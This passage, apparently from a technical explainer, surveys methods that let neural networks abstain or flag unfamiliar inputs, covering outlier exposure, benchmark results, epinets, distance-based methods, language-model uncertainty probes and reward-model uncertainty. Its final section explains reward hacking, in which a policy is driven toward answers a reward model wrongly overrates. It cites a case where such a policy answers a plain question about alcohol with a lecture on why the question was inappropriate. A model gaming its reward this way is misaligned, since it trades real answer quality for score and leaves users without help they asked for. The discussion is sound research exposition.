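Li and colleagues tested a very narrow unknown class. They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as the unknowns, then tested it on the remaining classes. It flagged bottles and cans, which are like cups, but could not reliably flag hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Hamsters probably share the features the network had learned, such as fur, like the dogs that another network confused with cats.

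A designer would normally collect far more than two kinds of unknown, so the experiment shows how the method fails but not how often. Training on more kinds of unknown reduces the problem up to a point. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as unknowns and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, a summary that penalises false alarms heavily when unknowns are rare. It was 0.785 with 10 classes, 0.851 with 30 and 0.853 with 50, and more classes barely improved it. The number of images mattered less, and using only 50,000 from Tiny Images made a negligible difference.

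How closely the unknown examples resemble the known classes also matters. Dhamija and colleagues found that training a digit classifier with letters as unknowns also made it robust to CIFAR photographs, but training it with photographs did not make it robust to letters. A network can tell a photograph from a digit by colour or background alone, and neither helps it tell a letter from a digit. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) likewise recommends using generated images close to the known classes for outlier exposure. However, when Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult unknowns more weight, detection of the hardest unknowns improved but detection of noise got slightly worse.

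Collecting close unknowns takes work, so some methods generate them. One earlier method trains an image generator to produce images near the boundary between the classes. In a comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, this raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.881 to 0.896, while real outside images raised it to 0.972.

Virtual Outlier Synthesis, by Du and colleagues (2022), generates artificial features rather than images. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each known class, draws points from the sparse edges, and trains the network to separate these points from real features using the energy score. This score depends on the overall level of the logits, so unlike softmax response, it can distinguish logits of 12 and 10 from logits of −8 and −10.

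The made-up points add an assumption that unknown inputs will land near the edges of the known clusters, but no information about the outside world. If the network gives a hamster the same features as a typical porcupine, the hamster lands in the middle of the porcupine cluster, and training on points near the edges won't help the network flag it.

### Tests that keep the categories apart

If the unknowns in training and testing include the same kinds of object, a good score may show only that the network recognises what it has already seen. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in the previous version of the benchmark and introduces a version designed to prevent it. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the unknown training images come from 597 ImageNet categories that don't overlap with the test categories. For ImageNet-200, which has 200 of ImageNet's classes,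 they come from the other 800. The unknown test images fall into a "near" group, which is harder to distinguish from the known images, and a "far" group.

The table gives average AUROCs. Only outlier exposure uses outside images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
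| Energy score | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.909 |
| Virtual Outlier Synthesis | 0.877 | 0.908 | 0.809 | 0.813 | 0.825 | 0.910 |
| Confidence branch | 0.898 | 0.929 | 0.716 | 0.689 | 0.791 | 0.904 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.883 | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.890 |

The confidence branch is the clearest test here of a separate head that learns only from familiar images. It did somewhat better than softmax response on CIFAR-10 and much worse on CIFAR-100. It also did worse on the full ImageNet, where it scored 0.707 on the near group, compared with 0.760 for softmax response. Virtual Outlier Synthesis scored almost the same as the energy score on an ordinary network, except on the far group for CIFAR-100, where it scored about 0.015 higher.

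Outlier exposure helped considerably on both CIFAR datasets, but on ImageNet-200 it gained only 0.015 on the near group and lost 0.011 on the far group. ASH, which modifies a trained network's features without using any outside images, scored 0.939 on that far group. Two of the three other methods that train on outside images scored below softmax response on the near group for CIFAR-100.

Part of the CIFAR gain may come from the source of the images rather than their content. The near group for CIFAR-100 is CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and both Tiny ImageNet and the outside training images come from ImageNet. A network could learn to tell ImageNet pictures from CIFAR pictures by how they were cropped or shrunk. If that gave it a perfect score on Tiny ImageNet, it would need only 0.766 on CIFAR-10 to average 0.883. On ImageNet-200, the known and unknown training images come from the same collection,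 so a network can't use this shortcut, and the gain on the near group was small.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test training with outside images on the full ImageNet, because it is hard to find images that don't overlap with the test categories. Someone designing a classifier that already covers a thousand kinds of objects has a similar problem, because the remaining unknowns are harder to collect in advance.

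### What exposure costs on familiar classes

Training a network to be uncertain about a wide range of images can also make it worse at recognising unusual versions of the classes it knows. Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without outlier exposure, using the same 597 categories of outside images. Exposure improved detection for most of the outside collections, though not for handwritten digits. But it reduced accuracy by over 10% on covariate-shifted images, such as blurred, foggy and pixelated versions of CIFAR-10 and pictures of the same classes from other collections.

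Accuracy may fall much less on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Li and colleagues describe a significant loss there too, but Zhang and colleagues, whose code and settings Li's team adapted, measured a fall from 95.06% to 94.63%. A designer who checked accuracy only on ordinary test images could therefore miss most of the loss.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose 10 of every 100 inputs are outside images and 30 are shifted images of known classes. If exposure lets the system decline three more of the outside images but lowers accuracy on the shifted ones by 10 percentage points, it prevents three errors and causes three. With fewer shifted images, it would prevent more errors than it caused. A separate head on frozen features would not change the class scores, but it could use only the differences the classifier had already learned.

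### Undefined inputs that follow a rule

When a rule determines which inputs are undefined, learning to flag them from labelled examples is an ordinary classification problem. A fraction is undefined exactly when its denominator is zero, however often such fractions occur, so a new undefined fraction has the same defining property as the labelled ones. By contrast, whether an aeroplane-like image comes from outside depends on what sources exist and how common they are.

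Suppose a network learns to divide a by b, with an extra output that should be 1 when b = 0 and 0 otherwise. If the training examples have b equal to −1, 0 and 1, and the output joins them with straight lines, it is 0.5 at b = 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would then reject 3/0.4, even though it is defined and equals 7.5. Adding defined examples at b = −0.01 and b = 0.01 shrinks the rejected range to denominators within 0.005 of zero. The designer knows where to put these examples because the rule is known, unlike in the gap in the one-dimensional example. But the output then needs a slope of 100 near zero, and training that favours small weights discourages steep slopes.

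The numerator is less of a problem. If the examples with b = 0 have many different numerators and all have the target 1, the simplest output that fits them ignores the numerator, so it would also be right for numerators outside the training range. But these examples would not teach the network to flag the square root of a negative number, which is undefined under a different rule. A designer who puts both cases in one "undefined" class has to supply examples of each.

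Blank frames also share a visible structure, even if their brightness varies slightly, but the full range of things that are neither cats nor dogs does not. Li and colleagues likewise say that a class for "anything else" can work only if its examples share a structure.

The experiments on unfamiliar images test this idea only indirectly. Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to familiar pictures and used the results as unknowns. The network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other unknowns, which suggests that a network readily learns a feature that all its "unknown" examples share. The abstaining network that learned to decline smudged images is similar evidence, although the smudges marked images with unreliable labels, not inputs without an answer.

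A direct test would train the extra output on zero denominators with some numerators and test it on others, including much larger ones. It would also include denominators very close to zero, to measure how many answerable inputs the output rejects, and a second kind of undefined operation that was absent from training. A line of ordinary code can check a rule as simple as b = 0 without error. A learned output is more useful when people can recognise the undefined cases but can't easily write the rule down, as with frames left almost blank by a faulty sensor.

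## Can the form of the output change what happens away from the data?

Training on examples labelled "unknown" works best for inputs that resemble those examples. A designer can instead choose a formula that makes an output behave in a particular way far from the training data. This could help ordinary networks, which can become more confident as an input moves away from the data.

### Confidence along a ray

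The logits of a ReLU network are made of a finite number of straight pieces. Multiplying an input by a growing number t moves it along a ray away from zero, and eventually it enters a piece it never leaves. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate. Suppose that for each unit of t, the cat logit rises by 0.3 and the dog logit by 0.1. The difference is 0.2t, so the network's confidence in "cat" is 0.88 at t = 10 and 0.99995 at t = 50.

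Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that confidence in one class approaches 1 along almost every ray, as long as no two logits end up with the same slope. The class output in the four-point example is flat beyond −2 and 2, so it would be an exception. Hein and colleagues think such exceptions are very unlikely in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling only moves the effect farther out. If T is 5, the network reaches the same confidence five times as far out.

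An ordinary abstention class adds a third logit that also changes at a constant rate. If it rises by 0.2 per unit of t, the three logits at t = 50 are 15, 5 and 10, and the abstention class gets a probability of less than 0.01. If it rises by 0.4, the abstention class gets more than 0.99. The class whose logit rises fastest eventually gets nearly all the probability, and the training data don't determine the slopes in directions without examples. A selection head that maps such a score to the range from 0 to 1 will likewise approach 0 or 1.

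Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying images of random noise by the smallest factor that raised the network's confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a limited range. But even after they cut the values back to that range, the ordinary networks were more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. Multiplying noise by 8.1 and then cutting it back leaves about 88% of the values at their maximum, so many of these images must have been almost white, similar to what a camera fault could produce.

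They then trained networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise images and on the most misleading images close to them. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average confidence on noise from 0.825 to 0.100 without increasing the test error, and raised the median scaling factor from 8.1 to 45.3. It did not help the networks detect unfamiliar images that look similar to the training data. The AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images was 0.856 before and 0.852 after.

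### An extra class that outgrows the others

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, change the formula for the extra class. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the features F₁, F₂ and so on. The logit of the extra class is a weighted sum of their squares:

w₁F₁² + w₂F₂² + … + b

All the weights w must be positive. Far from the data, the squared features grow faster than any weighted sum of the features, so the extra class eventually gets the highest score.

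For example, suppose there is only one feature, F, and that the cat logit is 3F and the extra logit is 0.1F² + 5.

| F | Cat logit | Extra logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 30 | 15 |
| 20 | 60 | 45 |
| 40 | 120 | 165 |

"Cat" has the highest probability when F is between about 1.8 and 28.2. With any positive weight, the extra class will have the highest probability once F is large enough, but how large depends on training. At F = 20, the network still assigns almost all the probability to "cat", even if no training image had a feature above 10.

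Rashid and colleagues prove that in a network of this kind, confidence in a real class cannot approach 1 along a ray. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the network predicts the extra class along almost every ray, provided no two features have the same slopes. That condition fails whenever two ReLU features are both switched off, but the argument requires only one feature that keeps growing.

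The formula doesn't help in a gap between two examples with the same label. Between bends, each feature changes linearly, so its square lies below the straight line joining the squared values at the two ends. If a feature is 1 at one training example and 3 at the next, its square is 4 halfway between them, while the average of the squares at the ends is 5. The extra logit is therefore lower in the middle of the gap than an ordinary extra logit with the same values at the two examples. If the "cat" logit is higher than the extra logit at both examples, it is also higher everywhere in between, unless the features bend inside the gap.

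In the experiments, the extra class was also trained on 300,000 outside images. The table shows the percentage of outside inputs that each method accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. The far-away inputs are noise images multiplied by 10,000.

| Known images | Outside inputs | Softmax response | Outlier exposure | Ordinary extra class | Squared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
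| CIFAR-10 | Far-away noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 58.8 | 33.4 | 26.5 | 27.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.2 | 80.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| Digits | Letters | 32.1 | 27.4 | 17.0 | 29.7 |

The squared features worked perfectly on far-away noise, as they did for all five collections of known images that Rashid and colleagues tested. The ordinary extra class accepted an average of 20.0% of the noise over five networks, with a reported spread of 20 points, which would result if one network accepted all the noise and the other four accepted none. With house numbers as the known images, the average was 80%, which would mean that four of the five networks failed. The argument about slopes predicts this variation between networks, since whether the extra class has the steepest logit depends largely on luck.

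On realistic images, the squared features did no better than an ordinary extra class, and they did much worse at telling letters from digits. The formula therefore helps far from the data, while the benefit near the data comes from the outside examples. For photographs, the formula has limited practical value, because a simple check of the pixel range would also catch noise multiplied by 10,000. It could matter more for measurements with no natural upper limit.

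### Copying a random network

Random network distillation uses a network's failure to generalise as the warning. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* to encourage game-playing programs to explore. In the procedure described by *HAC Explore* (2021), a target network with fixed random weights turns each input into a list of numbers, and a predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers on the inputs seen so far. The squared difference between their outputs is the novelty score, which should be low for inputs seen often and high for new ones.

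The four-point example shows how this differs from an ordinary "don't know" output. Suppose the target is x², so its values at −2, −1, 1 and 2 are 4, 1, 1 and 4. If the predictor joins these points with straight lines and extends the last line outwards, the scores are as follows.

| x | Target | Predictor | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (training example) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1.5 (narrow gap) | 2.25 | 2.5 | 0.06 |
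| 0 (wide gap) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (beyond the examples) | 16 | 10 | 36 |

The score flags x = 0 without any "unknown" examples and regardless of the labels. The predictor interpolates like the "don't know" output, but its target differs from example to example instead of always being 0. Here, doubling the width of a gap multiplies the largest score inside it by 16.

The score works only if the predictor copies the target poorly away from the training inputs. If the target were a straight line, the predictor would match it everywhere and the score would always be 0. Such a match is less likely when the target has many outputs. The separate output is necessary because the class scores contain nothing comparable, but the score is informative because of the fixed random target and the assumption that the predictor will not match it on unfamiliar inputs.

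The score also measures only novelty, so it would be low for blank frames a camera often produces and could be high for a cartoon cat.

Burda and colleagues reported that their program played Montezuma's Revenge, a video game known for being hard to explore, better than the average human. They believed it was the first to do so without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The result is good evidence that the score can guide exploration, but it doesn't test whether a threshold on the score separates known photographs from unknown ones. An exploring program can also recover from a misleading score, because visiting the same place again lowers the score.

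*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reports that the scores can be inconsistent even when the training inputs are spread evenly, and that using several random targets instead of one reduces the inconsistency. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses the same problem by drawing the target's outputs from a normal distribution. Its analysis assumes that the distributions for different inputs are independent, which the paper says may be untrue for similar inputs.

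### A small added network with a fixed random part

An epinet, introduced by Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, uses a similar idea to make one network behave like a large ensemble. It is a small network that adds a correction to the base network's logits:

logits(x, z) = base(x) + learned(x, z) + fixed(x, z)

Here z is a list of random numbers drawn again for each prediction. The fixed part has random weights that never change. The learned part starts near zero, and training with the usual classification loss adjusts it so that the total gives good predictions for every likely z. The learned part therefore has to cancel most of the fixed part at the training examples. Elsewhere the cancellation can fail, and the predictions then vary with z.

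Suppose z is a single number, the fixed part is z·x², and the learned part cancels it exactly at the four training points, with straight lines in between. Their sum is −z at x = 0 and 6z at x = 4. If z has a standard deviation of 1, the logit has a standard deviation of 1 in the gap at x = 0 and 6 at x = 4. These are the square roots of the novelty scores above.

Without the fixed random part, a learned part that always outputs zero would fit the labels as well as the base network does, and the loss would not favor outputs that vary with z. The constant zero would be another version of the flat "don't know" output. The added network therefore needs the fixed random part to measure uncertainty. Osband and colleagues likewise call the design of this part essential for good performance.

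"Epistemic Neural Networks" evaluates the epinet by its predictions for several labels at once. Like the paired labels of Johnson and colleagues, these predictions show whether a probability of 0.5 reflects real disagreement among people or something the network hasn't learned. But an epinet trains on single labels, so it relies on its fixed part for what paired labels would otherwise provide.

The fixed part therefore needs a suitable scale. Osband and colleagues prove that in a linear regression problem, an epinet approaches the correct distribution of answers as the list z grows longer, but they set the fixed part to the same scale as the distribution that generated the true weights. If that scale is unknown, an epinet's uncertainty can be the wrong size, like the disagreement in the ensembles that Young analysed.

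On ImageNet, a network with an epinet predicted groups of labels far better than an ensemble of 100 networks, although it had fewer parameters than two of them. The epinet hardly changed the predictions for single images. Suppose a logit difference of 2.5, which gives a confidence of 0.92, varies with z, the epinet's random input, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over z lowers the confidence only to about 0.89. This would barely affect a system that declines inputs using softmax response, even though the variation with z might be informative.

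*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022) tested the same networks on ImageNet-O, which contains images from outside ImageNet's classes. The epinet detected these images better than its base network, which did better than an ensemble, but even the epinet was not much better than guessing. The base network and the ensemble were more confident on the unknown images than on the familiar ones. The test used the largest class probability, averaged over 1,000 draws of z, so it doesn't show how well the variation between draws would have detected the unknown images. Lu and colleagues conclude that the network needs stronger built-in assumptions about the possibility of unfamiliar inputs, for example through altered training images.

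### Distance from the training examples

Some designs make the output depend on distance from the training examples. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each training example contributes to the logits, and its contribution shrinks with distance r as exp(−γr²), where the designer chooses γ to set how quickly it shrinks. Hein and colleagues prove that the class probabilities approach an even split far from every training example, the opposite of what happens in a ReLU network.

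An RBF network can also detect gaps in the training data. In the four-point example where every label is 1, suppose each point adds 2.5·exp(−γr²) to the logit for label 1 minus the logit for label 0. The table gives the confidence in label 1.

| x | γ = 2 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (training example) | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| −1.5 (narrow gap) | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0 (wide gap) | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 4 (beyond the examples) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

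With γ = 2, confidence drops in the wide gap but not in the narrow one. With γ = 10, it drops in both. The labels can't determine which value of γ is right, so γ is an assumption, like the known distance τ between familiar and outside inputs. This design needs no extra output because the ordinary class scores show the drop in confidence.

For photographs, practical methods measure distance using learned features instead of pixels. DUQ, a 2020 method by van Amersfoort and colleagues, gives each class a centre in the feature space, and its confidence falls with distance from the nearest centre. SNGP, from the same year, replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features.

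Both methods can fail through feature collapse, in which the network gives different inputs nearly the same features, as in the earlier example of dogs and cats. DUQ tries to prevent this by penalising outputs that react too little or too much to changes in the input. SNGP tries to prevent it by limiting the size of the weights in residual layers, which output h + g(h) for an input h.

Suppose two inputs to a residual layer are a distance d apart, and the values of g at those inputs differ by at most 0.5d. The layer's outputs are then between 0.5d and 1.5d apart, so the layer can't merge them. But after ten such layers, the guaranteed minimum distance is only 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of the original. The constraint also preserves distances between inputs whether or not those distances matter. For example, two photographs of the same cat can differ in more pixels than a photograph of a cat and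 one of a dog in the same pose.

The comparison by Rashid and colleagues includes a related method that fits bell curves to the features of an ordinarily trained network and uses the density as its score. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this method accepted none of the far-away noise, but it accepted 71.0% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 58.8% for softmax response. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, it accepted only 0.6% of handwritten digits, compared with 74.8% for softmax response. Measuring distance thus helped greatly when the features separated training images from unfamiliar ones, but did worse than softmax response when they did not. In the ImageNet comparison by Osband and colleagues, the epinet predicted groups of labels better than SNGP, but the comparison did not measure how well either method detected unfamiliar images.

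### When predictions drift towards a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move towards a constant close to the best single prediction a network could make without using the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that prediction is a probability of 0.1 for each class. For a head that predicts a variance, it is the large variance of all the training labels. The theorem by Hein and colleagues suggests the opposite, that networks become overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

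They found this pattern in eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred and noisy images, sketches, and reviews by new users. To measure how unfamiliar each collection was, they trained a simple model to distinguish it from the training data. They compared this measure with the average distance of the predictions from the constant, which can be small even if the network remains confident on some inputs. Of the reviews, they kept only those that the network had misclassified, which probably strengthened the pattern, since networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

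Their explanation is that the features of an unfamiliar input shrink in length as they pass through the network. Training shapes each layer's weights to respond to the few directions in which the features of familiar inputs vary. An unfamiliar input's features point partly in other directions, so each layer passes on less of the signal. If each layer passed on 90% of a familiar signal and 60% of an unfamiliar one, five layers would leave 59% of the first and 8% of the second. The constant terms in each layer then dominate the output for the unfamiliar input. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinking in several networks and also found that the constant terms alone gave an output close to the best constant prediction.

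A designer can use this by making abstention the best constant choice. Kang and colleagues gave a network a reward of +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and trained it to predict the reward for every option. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining is better. As the predictions move towards these averages, the network should abstain more often.

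Kang and colleagues compared a network that had an abstain option with an ordinary classifier that never abstained, using four image datasets. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the network with the abstain option increasingly outperformed the classifier as the images became less familiar. It also came fairly close to a classifier whose threshold they had adjusted using the unfamiliar images. The researchers did not claim that their method was better than the best existing ones.

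The abstain output contributes nothing to this result. Its target is 0 for every input, so it can be as flat as the "don't know" output in the four-point example. All the information is in the predicted rewards for the real classes, which fall below 0 when the network is unsure. With these rewards, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above 0.8, which is Chow's rule with c = 0.2. An ordinary classifier could apply the same threshold, and it would abstain when every class had a probability of 0.1. The comparison with a classifier that had no threshold therefore shows the value of choosing the right rewards, not of adding an output.

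The default also depends on how common the classes are. If 90% of the training images show cats, always answering "cat" earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5, more than abstaining would. A network that drifted towards the best constant answer on unfamiliar inputs would then answer "cat". The unfamiliar images in these tests still belonged to the known classes, so the tests don't show how often the network would abstain on an aeroplane or a blank frame.

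### Short features and long ones

Kang and colleagues found two exceptions to the drift. Digits altered to fool a classifier moved its predictions further from the constant, and speckled noise added to face photographs had the same effect. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it responded to the uneven texture as it would to wrinkles. Blurring the same photographs moved the predictions towards the constant. With both the altered digits and the noise, the features became longer instead of shorter.

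Feature length also explains how these findings fit with the theorem of Hein and colleagues. Multiplying an image by larger and larger numbers eventually makes its features longer, so the differences between the logits grow. Changing what an image shows, while keeping its pixel values in the normal range, often makes the features shorter. The theory by Kang and colleagues covers only inputs of limited size, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

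The drift within the normal range is also far from complete. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues tested had an average confidence of 0.949 on familiar images, 0.825 on noise, 0.800 on house numbers and 0.764 on CIFAR-100 images. A complete drift to the constant would have reduced the last three to 0.10. If the network abstained below a confidence of 0.8, it would probably still answer for a large share of the unfamiliar images. The nearly white images on which it was more than 95% confident also had pixel values in the normal range.

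An output designed for one kind of unfamiliar input can therefore miss another. The squared features in the design by Rashid and colleagues are smallest when the features are zero, so the formula does not automatically flag inputs whose features shrink. In the example with one feature, the extra class won below 1.8 only because b was 5. With b = −5, "cat" would win there too. Training sets b, so protection against inputs with small features again depends on the outside examples the designer collected.

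## Language models and reward models

A language model can write "I don't know" because its output is text. It has also been trained on a huge collection of text, which covers far more kinds of input than a set of cat and dog photographs. An added uncertainty output therefore competes with both the probabilities the model assigns to its own words and its written statements about whether it can answer correctly.

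### Token probabilities and the model's own statement

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes one logit for each token in its vocabulary and applies softmax to them, so it works like a classifier with thousands of classes. But the probability of a particular wording can differ from the probability that the answer is right. Suppose a model asked for the first US president writes "Washington" 50% of the time and "George Washington" 40% of the time. It names the right person 90% of the time, but its most probable wording has a probability of only 50%.

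Lettered options avoid this problem. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. When the questions labelled their options (A), (B) and so on, the probabilities that the largest models gave the letters closely matched how often those answers were right. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and less well calibrated. This option acts as an abstention class, so the models' good calibration on real answers did not extend to the probability they gave to none of them being right.

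For open-ended questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as the score. The method worked better with larger models, and often improved when the model saw several of its own answers to the question before judging one. It needs no added output, but it can only score a finished answer.

### Heads that predict whether an answer will be right

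Kadavath and colleagues also trained a head to estimate, before the model writes an answer, the chance that the model knows it. The training target is the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct, such as 0.4 if 12 of 30 are right. The head therefore learns from graded answers, which provide information that the token probabilities alone do not.

A head trained only on trivia questions could also help separate the arithmetic, programming and story-completion problems the model could solve from those it could not, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these tasks. A designer could use the head to rank problems in a new subject but would need some graded answers from that subject to choose a threshold.

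One result suggests that such a head learns more than which questions are hard for any model. Its estimate rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer or a useful hint, although it had trained only on bare questions. Kadavath and colleagues also compared two models of roughly equal ability that had trained on different text. Each head was somewhat better at predicting its own model's success than the other model's. The difference was small, so much of what the heads learned may have been which questions are hard in general.

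*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) describes heads that check individual claims in a model's answer. Their main inputs are attention maps, which record how much weight the model gives to each earlier token as it processes a new one. The paper reports that these heads detected false claims better than methods that don't train on labelled claims, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and that they also worked in languages they weren't trained on.

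That comparison measures the value of the labelled claims as well as the heads, as with the abstention class trained on outside images. Attention maps cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, but they could still help because they may preserve patterns that the last layer has discarded, as earlier layers did for the variance heads of Jordahn and colleagues.

### A token for "I don't know"

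*I Don't Know* (2024) adds an [IDK] token to the model's vocabulary and continues training on ordinary text. The training objective encourages the model to give [IDK] some probability when it is uncertain about the next token. For example, if the model would wrongly answer "Germany", it should produce [IDK] instead. The method needs no labels for what the model has learned, and the paper reports that the behaviour carries over to answering questions.

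The training signal comes from the model's own difficulty in predicting text, much as Self-Adaptive Training uses a network's past predictions. A perfect fit is unlikely to remove this signal, because nobody could predict every next word in a large collection of text. But this unpredictability is also a weakness, because a wide spread of probabilities does not always mean that the model lacks a fact. Many words are acceptable after "My favourite colour is", for example. Training on ordinary text alone could therefore make the token reflect a mix of label uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty.

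### Stopping partway through an answer

Many language models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so they have more chances to abstain. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small network, called a probe, to the model's last-layer features. After every token, the probe estimates the chance that the final answer will be right, and the system stops if the estimate falls below a threshold. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer 0 and stopping r, the threshold is r. This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − r, applied at each token.

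To train the probe, Davidov and colleagues had the model solve problems, then labeled every token in a solution as right or wrong according to the final answer. Unlike heads on perfectly fitted image networks, the probe had no shortage of errors to learn from. Phi-3, one of the two models they tested, got 84% of its problems wrong on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems.

The rule can stop too early and do worse than a rule that waits. Suppose r is 0.5 and the chance of success has fallen to 0.4, but the next step will either raise it to 0.8 or lower it to 0, with equal probability. Stopping now is worth 0.5. Continuing for one step, then stopping only if the chance has fallen to 0, is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. Davidov and colleagues do prove that, with correct estimates, their rule never does worse than a model that always answers.

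They also prove that the rule is optimal if the underlying model is optimal. This result has little relevance to real models, because when answers are simply right or wrong, an optimal model would solve every solvable problem and need to abstain only on the others.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on OlympiadBench when each method declined 90% of the problems. The fixed-point methods decided after 100 tokens whether to decline.

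| Model | No abstention | Best method before answering | Best method at a fixed point | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16 | 34 | 33 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 43 | 69 | 75 | 91 |

The simpler methods included the same kind of probe used only once, the model's yes-or-no reply to "Can you correctly answer this question?", and special "abstain" and "do not abstain" tokens that the model was trained to use. On mathematics, the replies and the special tokens often did no better than answering every question. The single probe was the strongest of the methods that decided before the model began to answer. The features therefore contained information about likely errors that the replies and tokens did not express well.

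Most of the remaining gain seems to come from the reasoning, since the probe at every token has the same design as the single probe but can use more of the solution. None of the three simpler methods used the model's probabilities for the tokens in its solution, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probe adds anything to those probabilities.

High accuracy on the answered problems also doesn't reflect the many correct answers lost by abstaining. Out of 1,000 problems, Phi-3 would solve about 160 if it answered them all. With the probe, it answers 100 and gets 64 right, so it gives up about 96 correct answers to avoid about 804 wrong ones.

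A probe trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, worked almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer from OlympiadBench to GSM8K was slightly worse but still beat all the simpler methods. Both datasets contain mathematics, so this is weaker evidence of generalisation than the tests on new tasks by Kadavath and colleagues. Davidov and colleagues also used the method to avoid toxic text. Using the probe to decline 30% of prompts left only non-toxic responses, while using the model's own assessment required declining 60%. That assessment was the strongest of the simpler methods on this task, so its failure on mathematics does not mean it is useless in general.

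The two models are small by current standards, with about 4 and 7 billion parameters. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models evaluated their own answers better, so a probe might add less to a larger model.

### Why rare errors matter to a reward model

A reward model scores a language model's answers, usually so that developers can train the language model to produce answers with higher scores. The language model in this process is the policy. To train the reward model, people compare two answers to the same prompt. In the standard design, the reward model gives the answers scores r₁ and r₂, and the probability that a person prefers the first is

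1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

For a pair of answers, this provides a confidence much like softmax response. It provides none for a single answer, because a score of 3 does not indicate whether that score is well founded. During policy training the reward model scores answers one at a time, so a separate uncertainty output would provide information that the score lacks, as it does in ordinary regression.

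Errors on unfamiliar answers also matter more for reward models than for classifiers, because training selects for them. Suppose one in 1,000 answers contains a flaw that the reward model wrongly gives a very high score. If a system generates 512 answers and picks the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one has the flaw is about 40%.

Training the policy can raise the share of flawed answers much further. The usual objective rewards high scores but penalises the policy, with strength β, for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With β = 1 and scores of 0 for ordinary answers and 10 for flawed ones, the multiplier for flawed answers is about 22,000, and their share rises from 0.1% to about 96%.

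This is reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality of the answers falls. In an example from *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a policy trained with a standard reward model answered the question "How much alcohol can I drink per day?" with a long lecture on why the question was inappropriate.

### Lowering an uncertain reward

A natural response is to lower the reward when the reward model is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a formula for how much to lower it, given a distribution of possible rewards for each answer. The distribution can come from an ensemble or from a model that outputs a spread. The reward to use is

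−β·log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the possible rewards. Low rewards make exp(−r/β) large, so they have more influence than high ones. For a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose eight members of an ensemble give an answer a reward of 2 and the other two give it −2, so the mean is 1.2. The table compares the exact formula with the simpler formula for a bell curve.

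| β | Exact formula | Bell-curve version |
|---|---|---|
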